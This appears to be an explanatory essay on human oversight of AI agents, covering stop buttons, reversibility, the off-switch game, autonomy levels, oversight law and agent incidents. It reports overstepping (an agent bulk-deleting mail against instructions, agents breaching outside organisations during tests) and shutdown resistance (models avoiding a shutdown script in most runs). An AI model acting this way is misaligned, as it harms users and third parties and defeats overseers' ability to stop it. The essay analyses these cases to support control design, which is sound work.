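This explanation is plausible, though Yue had not worked out every detail. She had also deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she might have missed something. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence of what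 was in the model's context when it deleted the mail.

Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, but her messages had no effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, her messages failed because she added other words. Someone in a hurry will not remember an exact phrase, so an emergency control should be a button, or at least accept anything that looks like an order to stop. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on how the model interpreted a message.

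The agent reported that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of messages. People can usually recover mail from a trash folder or an archive for some time, so the permanent loss may have been small. Hindustan Times does not report whether she got the messages back.

### Instructions in words and limits in software

Yan uses this incident to distinguish an instruction in ordinary language, which the model reads and usually follows, from a limit enforced by software outside the model, which applies even if the instruction is no longer in the model's context. If Yue had given the agent read-only access to her mail, it could not have moved any messages, even if compaction had erased her instruction.

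Models may fail to follow an instruction because they ignore it or because it has dropped out of their context. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that unfollowed instructions contributed to 56. The model had ignored an instruction in 38 of these and had lost one from its context in 28; some reports involved both. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it could not follow one that is no longer in its context.

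After the incident, the agent wrote itself a rule, in a memory file that survives compaction, to get approval before any bulk operation. The agent could still fail to follow that rule. To enforce it, the harness would need a permission gate that blocked the deletion command until Yue approved it. The gate would only check commands sent through it, so an agent that can also run commands directly on the computer may be able to bypass it.

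The wording of instructions can also strongly affect whether a model lets itself be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

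Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance to shutdown in three models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad therefore considers the test weak evidence that future systems will resist shutdown when it matters most, particularly since nothing harmful was at stake in the maths problems. All three resistant models also date from 2025. But a person with a runaway agent has no time to experiment with phrasing, so a stop control should not depend on how the instruction is worded.

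Some requests cannot become enforced limits. Software can block every deletion or every message to an outside address, but it cannot reliably block "anything that would annoy a supplier", because someone has to judge what would annoy them. The manager can use enforced limits to prevent the worst outcomes, and can leave matters of judgement to instructions if she is able to correct the results.

### Making actions reversible

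Designers have several ways to keep an action reversible:

- A *draft* keeps a message or document private until someone releases it.
- *Delayed sending* holds a finished message for a set time, during which the sender can cancel it.
- A *trash folder* keeps deleted items until a deadline passes or someone empties it.
- A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the whole state at one moment, to which a person or agent can return.
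- *Version control* keeps successive versions of files, with a record of who changed what.

The table sorts the inbox assistant's actions by how far the manager can undo them.

| Action | Can she undo it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Label or archive a message | Yes | A record of where it was before |
| Write a reply without sending it | Yes | Nothing more |
| Delete a message | Yes, until the trash is empty | A trash folder that the assistant cannot empty |
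| Cancel a room booking | The calendar entry, but perhaps not the room | Keeping the room until she confirms |
| Send a meeting invitation | Partly, since she can cancel it but people may have seen it | A delay before sending |
| Send a reply | No | A delay before sending |
| Send the staff list to an outsider | No | An enforced block |

A delay makes sending reversible for a while by moving the point of no return. Suppose the assistant writes two replies a minute, all with the wrong date, and the manager notices after eight minutes. If the replies leave immediately, 16 suppliers have the wrong date. If the outbox holds each one for ten minutes, none has left and she can cancel them all. The number she cannot recall is:

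replies per minute × (minutes until she notices − minutes of delay)

If the delay is longer than the time she takes to notice, no replies go out before she can cancel them. If she notices after 15 minutes, ten replies have gone and she can still cancel the other 20. A ten-minute delay is useless once she has gone home, so the outbox should hold overnight replies until morning. Longer delays also make a supplier with an urgent question wait longer for an answer.

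Users who notice harm quickly may still be unable to undo it if no earlier state was saved. In the file incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known. Among the cases where recoverability was known, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial work to repair, for example from backups, and 31% were easy to fix. Some of the lost work was code not yet saved to version control. People may be more likely to report incidents that destroyed something, so these percentages probably overstate how often agents do permanent damage.

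The file system that Zhong and colleagues built combines several of these methods. It holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen them, and it takes snapshots as the agent works, so the agent can see what each command changed and return to an earlier snapshot. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, agents mistook the changes for part of the job, but the user could still reject them before they reached the real files.

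Rolling back can itself cause damage. If the manager restores the whole calendar to its state at midnight, she also erases the appointment that a colleague added at 8 am. She would do better to reverse only the assistant's changes, which requires a log that separates them from everyone else's. Restoring data also does not reverse effects outside the system. If a visitor has already cancelled his train ticket because the meeting vanished, he will still need to book another after she restores the entry.

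### The off-switch game

All these controls work only if the machine does not disable them. A machine with a fixed goal may have a reason to disable its off switch, because it usually cannot achieve the goal after being turned off. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Off-Switch Game* a way to give a machine an incentive to leave its off switch working.

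In the model, a machine is considering one action, whose value to a person is U. The machine aims to do what is best for her, but it does not know U. It can act without asking, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose she judges correctly, and allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting then gives U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which is the larger of the two in every case. Without her, the machine has to choose one course for all cases. Deferring can therefore never be worse on average:

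E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E means expected value. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. For example, U could be +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4.

| The machine's choice | Result if the action is good | Average result if it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
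| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to someone who catches 13.6% of bad actions | +10 | −17.3 | −0.9 |

The last row assumes that she approves every good action but rarely stops a bad one. The catch rate comes from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands and is only an illustration, since office workers checking calendar entries might do much better or worse. With these values, deferring to her is better than doing nothing only if she catches at least 25% of bad actions.

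Whether she can undo an action affects the result more than how attentive she is. If she can undo most of the damage, so that a bad action is worth −2 instead of −20, acting without asking is worth 5.2, deferring to the careless person is worth 5.3, and deferring to the perfect one is worth 6. A designer who doubts that people will read the prompts can therefore gain more by adding an undo button than by adding another prompt.

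The machine's incentive to let a person switch it off depends on treating the person's decision as information about whether its action is good. A lightning strike that cuts the power gives no such information, so the machine gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to wait but is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

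### Objections to the model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves considered people who make mistakes. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They model an error-prone person as allowing an action with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

A larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, she allows the action worth +10 about 88% of the time and the one worth −20 about 2% of the time, so her mistakes are rarer when the stakes are higher. But the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so the model may underestimate how often tired or distracted people make serious mistakes.

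A person's mistakes can also give the machine a reason to bypass her. Suppose the action has a 0.8 probability of being good, and acting without asking is therefore worth 4. If she refuses a tenth of the good actions and catches only 13.6% of the bad ones, deferring to her is worth 3.7. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is a feature or a bug. Ignoring the command makes sense when the toddler gives it, but a machine that wrongly judged an adult to be incompetent would ignore her commands too.

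The machine may also misread a correct answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel that could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The advantage is so small that asking becomes the worse choice if the assistant mishears yes as no, or no as yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth also points out that the theorem assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Some other decision rules, including ones that give extra weight to the worst case, can lead a machine to avoid information. Today's language models are not obviously designed to follow any of these rules.

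Another assumption is that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption in an example about deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code works with. Each combination is equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
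|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, her best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and waits only with the riskier version 2.0 code. The best policy therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, because she can then make every decision herself. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the person more information, can make the assistant defer less.

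The basic game also ignores the demands on her attention, whereas Horvitz's rule includes the effort of answering. In the game, the off switch is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises the objection that matters most for an emergency stop. The machine's incentive to obey comes from its model of what people value, and that model may be wrong. In the paper's example, a machine has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function, and it does not know that the error is possible. In half of the faulty cases, the machine takes an action worth −50 even if the person tells it to shut down, because it calculates that carrying on is better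 whatever the person says. The average loss from the error is 2.5, which is more than the best possible gain of 2, so the person would be better off without the machine.

Carey then hard-codes the machine to shut down on command. The person can now achieve an expected value of 0.9, but the losses return if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. He concludes that unless designers get everything right, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". For the inbox assistant, that means putting the stop button in the harness, where it cuts off tool calls directly, and giving the assistant no tool that can change the button.

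## Deciding how much human involvement a task needs

A stop button limits the damage when a machine has too much freedom, but someone has to decide beforehand how much freedom to give it. The office manager might let her inbox assistant file newsletters without her review. She might also read every reply it drafts before it goes to a customer, and handle room bookings herself. Six criteria explain most of the differences in her involvement.

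| Criterion | She should be more involved if |
|---|---|
| Harm | A mistake would do serious damage, to her or to anyone else |
| Reversibility | Nobody could fully undo the mistake |
| Intent | The assistant cannot tell what she wants |
| Time | She can answer before the action is due |
| Judgement | She would spot mistakes that the assistant makes |
| Responsibility | She has to answer for the result |

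### How the criteria combine

Some of the criteria fit into a rough test of whether she should check an action before it happens. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, and c the share of wrong actions she would catch. H is the harm that would remain after she had undone what she could, and k is the effort of checking, including any delay. Ignoring good actions that she refuses by mistake, checking is worthwhile if:

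p × c × H > k

Suppose that 5% of the assistant's replies contain a mistake, that each would take an hour to sort out with the customer, and that she would catch 80% of them by reading the replies first. Reading a reply then saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes her a minute. If 5% of the newsletter labels are wrong but each takes a minute to fix, checking a label saves only 2.4 seconds on average at the same catch rate.

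High stakes alone don't justify a human check. Suppose one command in 100 would destroy ten hours of work, and reading a command properly takes a minute. If a reviewer caught 80% of the bad commands, each check would save 4.8 minutes on average. If she caught only 13.6%, the share that professional testers refused when Claude Code showed them dangerous commands, each check would save 49 seconds, which is less time than it takes. In the second case, a designer would do better to keep a backup, which reduces the loss from a bad command, or to find a better checker.

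Uncertainty about intent raises both p, because the assistant is more likely to be wrong, and c, because she knows best what she meant. Both effects make the question about the two identical-looking calendar entries worth asking.

Time can rule out a check altogether, as it does for an airbag.

Responsibility is a separate consideration because it concerns who is entitled to decide. If the manager signs the company's tax return, she needs enough time and information to review it and the option to refuse, even if the software makes fewer errors than she does. Otherwise, her signature makes her the person to blame for errors without making the return more accurate.

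### A design procedure applied to three inbox tasks

Parasuraman and colleagues apply criteria like these in a set order. A designer first chooses a provisional level of automation for each of their four functions, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. The designer then asks how that choice would affect the person, and changes it if the effects are bad. After that, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and what its mistakes would lead to. This may change the levels again, so the designer repeats the checks.

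Effects on people come first because automation changes their work as well as replacing some of it. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) lists four to look for: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. It adds ease of integration with other systems to the later checks.

*Sorting messages.* Automatic sorting reduces the manager's workload, and she has little skill to lose. She may stop checking all but the top folder and become less aware of what suppliers are asking for. The assistant will sometimes misfile a message. She can usually correct this in a second, but an urgent message might go unseen until its deadline has passed. The assistant can therefore sort alone if it leaves anything urgent or doubtful in the main inbox.

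The assistant should draft replies to customers for the manager to correct and send. Its drafts may be reliable on opening hours but much less so on refunds, and she cannot take back a reply that a customer has read. If the assistant writes and sends every reply, she no longer knows what the company has promised, and over the years she gets worse at writing difficult replies. She could let it send simple acknowledgements, and write the hardest replies herself to keep in practice.

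*Deleting an archive.* Suppose the archive holds 40,000 old messages. The manager doesn't need to delete it today, and a mistake may go unnoticed until an auditor asks for a contract two years later. A "Delete 40,000 messages?" prompt would make her responsible without helping her judge. Reading a sample would help, but not enough. If she reads 60 messages at random and none matters, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the archive matters, which could still be nearly 2,000 messages.

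| Task | What the assistant does alone | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Reads, classifies and files | Sees doubtful messages and looks through the folders weekly |
| Replying | Reads, finds the facts and drafts | Corrects and sends |
| Deleting an archive | Groups messages by age, sender and type | Chooses which groups can go, after checking what the company must keep |

For the archive, the assistant could then move the chosen groups to a folder that it cannot empty, and a second person could permanently delete them after six months. This helps more than another approval prompt because it gives people time to discover a mistake that neither person would have spotted in advance.

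The procedure lists the right things to consider but doesn't weight them, so two careful designers could reach different answers. For an action like deleting the archive, considering the consequences first is also quicker, because they rule out most of the levels at once.

### Levels that change during use

The right level of autonomy can change during a task. The assistant can safely ask about bookings while the manager is at her desk, but has to leave them unchanged once she has gone home. Johnson (2025) distinguishes *adaptive* systems, which change their own level in response to an event or the person's workload or performance, from *adaptable* systems, where the person changes the level.

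Several experiments suggest that letting people choose the level of automation has disadvantages. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people had to detect visual and auditory targets. Some could choose among four levels of automation, while others used a level the researchers picked. Those with the fixed level performed better. People with weaker control of their attention tended to choose higher levels, so a person's choice may reflect both what the task needs and how well they are coping.

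Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, gave people three tasks at once (monitoring gauges, managing resources and tracking a target). The tracking task could switch between manual and automatic. In one experiment the software switched it according to the participant's brain activity, and in the other the participants switched it themselves. Participants who controlled the switching did worse at managing resources, reported a higher workload and were less aware of the gauge settings than those using the brain-based system. Knowing the gauge settings is the simplest kind of awareness, though, and doesn't show that people using the brain-based system understood the situation better.

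Adaptive systems don't always reduce workload. *What to Automate* (2013) compared two aids for operators, auditory alerts and automatic driving, and found that adaptive automation reduced workload with the alerts but increased it with automatic driving. Operators may find it more tiring when a machine keeps taking over and handing back the controls than when it does neither.

As a middle course, the computer can suggest a change of level and let the person accept or refuse it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* compared such suggestions with changes that the computer imposed. The researchers expected people to need some control when the automation gathered information or carried out actions, and imposed changes to work better for analysis and decision-making. They also noted that answering a suggestion is extra work.

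These experiments used laboratory tasks that kept people constantly busy. A manager who sets her assistant's limits once a week has far more time to choose well. The results are a good reason not to make her adjust the level of autonomy during demanding work, but a much weaker reason to let the assistant raise its own level. An assistant that starts sending replies without asking her, because she approved the last ten, creates the kind of mode error that surprised pilots.

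A sensible compromise is to let the system reduce its own autonomy but require a person to increase it. For example, the assistant could stop deleting things when its guesses become less certain. It should put those deletions on hold, because handing her an urgent task without warning would repeat the problem of the autopilot that disengages in an emergency.

### How much autonomy developers accept

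The criteria so far concern what would work well. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studied what people are willing to accept. It asked software developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The study used 1,535 answers from 448 developers, and each answer was about one kind of task.

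Three language models sorted the answers into five levels, using fixed rules and a majority vote. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed closely with the result. Each level is the most autonomy that the developer would accept for the task:

1. AI has no part in it.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
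4. AI decides and acts unless the developer objects.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

The median answer was level 3, with 74% of answers at or below it, 10% at level 4, and 16% at level 5. Few developers seemed to want level 4, where they could object but did not have to approve.

The median was level 3 for writing code, testing and running systems, and level 2 for design and for work with people, such as mentoring. Developers accepted more autonomy for testing and security than for writing code, perhaps because testing and security work already includes checking.

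Choudhuri and colleagues also asked how developers felt about each task. Developers accepted less autonomy on tasks they identified with more closely. How valuable or demanding they found a task, and how accountable they felt for it, had no reliable effect on the overall level of autonomy they accepted. Wu and colleagues summarise the survey as finding lower autonomy for tasks that developers were responsible for and higher autonomy for demanding ones, but these effects appeared only at particular steps on the scale.

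Developers who felt more accountable were less likely to accept the step from level 2 to level 3, where AI starts to do the work. An increase of one standard deviation in how accountable they felt multiplied the odds of accepting this step by 0.82, which would lower a 50% chance to about 45%. At the step from level 3 to level 4, where approval becomes optional, demand multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.20 and identity lowered them.

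The result for demand is a little worrying, because people with too much to do are more willing to give up decisions but have the least attention left for supervising. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend separating routine work, which developers can hand over safely, from difficult work that teaches them the judgement they need to check AI.

Differences between developers mattered more than any of these factors. People with more AI experience or a greater tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, but all the measured factors together explained only about 7% of the variation. Adding consistent differences between individuals raised this to 49%. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied more between people than between activities. A company that sets one default for all its developers will therefore annoy many of them.

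The survey is limited because all the developers worked for one company that encourages them to use AI, and only 448 of the 8,000 invited gave usable answers. It also measured preferences, and although enjoying writing code is a good reason for a developer to keep doing it, that enjoyment does not make the code better.

### Whether adding a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, using a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons in total.

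They report the results as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. Combinations did much better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

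In one set of experiments, combining people with an AI gave better results than the AI alone on one task and worse results on another. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

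The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). The gain could be due to chance, since it came from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 comparisons contributed to the second figure, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

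The newer analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work this way, too few to tell whether it helped. In the newer analysis, explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas in the 2024 analysis they made no significant difference. The explanations may simply have made people accept more of the AI's answers, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

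The experiments vary greatly, and comparing types of task cannot prove what caused a difference. The AI agents that ran the 2026 analysis may also have missed studies or misread numbers, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments support the same conclusion.

This evidence supports dividing the work between people and machines rather than having a person check everything. The manager should decide on room bookings, which she knows more about than the assistant does, and leave the newsletters to the assistant. But the meta-analyses measure average performance, such as accuracy and speed, so they are a poor guide to the value of a person who agrees with the machine 9,999 times and prevents a disaster once. They also leave out reasons for involving people that are unrelated to accuracy, several of which appear in law.

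### What the law requires

Suppose the manager's assistant starts to screen job applications, which the European Union's AI Act classes as a *high-risk* use. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems.

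Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

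Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A job applicant rejected by the assistant could use this right, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about how developers build the system.

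These protections are weakened by the word "solely", which limits them to decisions made without human involvement. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that companies can escape them by setting up a department of human reviewers, without seriously considering the technology's risks. European data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

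The US Department of Defense has a looser rule for weapons. The 2023 edition of its Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot, but senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, including those that protect crewed ships from attacks too fast for people to handle.

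The directive therefore gives more weight to time than either European law does, although the possible harm is greater. It relies on people's judgement before the weapon is used, which makes sense only if the tests resemble real battles. Judgement after the decision, which the GDPR relies on, is useful for a rejected applicant but would come too late for anyone hit by the weapon.

### Green's objection and some replies

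All these rules assume that the people involved can do the job. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight. He adds that the policies can then do harm, because a government that wants to use a faulty algorithm can reassure the public by promising that an official will review each decision. The official is then left to take the blame when the algorithm fails.

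Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their officials could oversee it, before adopting it. The public could then review and approve the case. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for AI in government, so Green's argument is still relevant.

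Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be involved in a decision not only to catch errors but also to give reasons, treat someone with dignity, or take responsibility. An official who cannot improve on an algorithm's accuracy may still be able to listen to a family that has lost its benefits. Crootof and her colleagues think lawmakers should specify which role they want a person to play and give that person the means to play it.

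Another reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) say the overseer needs four things: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and suitable intentions. An official who has three minutes for each case and whose manager discourages refusals lacks at least two of these.

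These replies do not justify the policies Green criticises, which often require a person without checking whether any such conditions are met. They do show that institutional review cannot entirely replace people. A public hearing may stop an agency from buying a bad algorithm, but someone still has to notice when a good algorithm confuses two people with the same name.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

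The same disagreement now exists over AI agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They rank agents that can write and run new code by themselves as the most autonomous. They give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

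*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion but applies it to systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. A ban on such systems would cover very little that companies sell today, while a ban based on the first definition might cover programming agents in everyday use, which already write and run code, though usually within limits that people set.

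Anthropic expects that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and wants regulators to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and step in. This does not directly contradict Mitchell and colleagues, since an agent that someone can watch and stop is not fully autonomous. They disagree more about what counts as control. A person who could stop an agent but rarely looks at it would formally meet Anthropic's test.

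A third group would grant agents autonomy on the basis of evidence, as in the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose and ExxonMobil's review procedure. Many developers seem to take a similar view, though in more than half of the answers to Wu and colleagues' survey, respondents asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible as well as reliable.

Evidence can justify autonomy much sooner for minor actions than for dangerous ones. If an assistant files 300 messages without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 1%, which is good enough for filing newsletters. Showing with the same confidence that it makes a disastrous mistake less than once in 10,000 actions would take about 30,000 actions without one. Those actions must also resemble the ones it will face later, and a new model or tool may mean collecting the evidence again. Irreversible actions are rare in usage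 data, so evidence about them accumulates slowly.

Several incidents in 2026 are relevant to all three positions. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during tests with faulty settings, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a model that had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

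These incidents support Mitchell and colleagues' claim that giving up control is risky, and show that the harm can fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A user who is willing to risk her own files cannot accept that risk on behalf of another company. But people could not practically have approved every action when 1,200 agents were exchanging tens of thousands of messages. Limits on what the agents could access, and monitoring that could stop them, had a better chance of working, provided someone had checked the limits.

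They are also a problem for the idea that agents should earn autonomy, because the agents did the damage during tests meant to show how far to trust them. A developer therefore has to contain an agent before having that evidence. The tests are a poor guide to how often an office assistant will exceed its instructions, since they involved hacking tasks that aren't part of managing an inbox.
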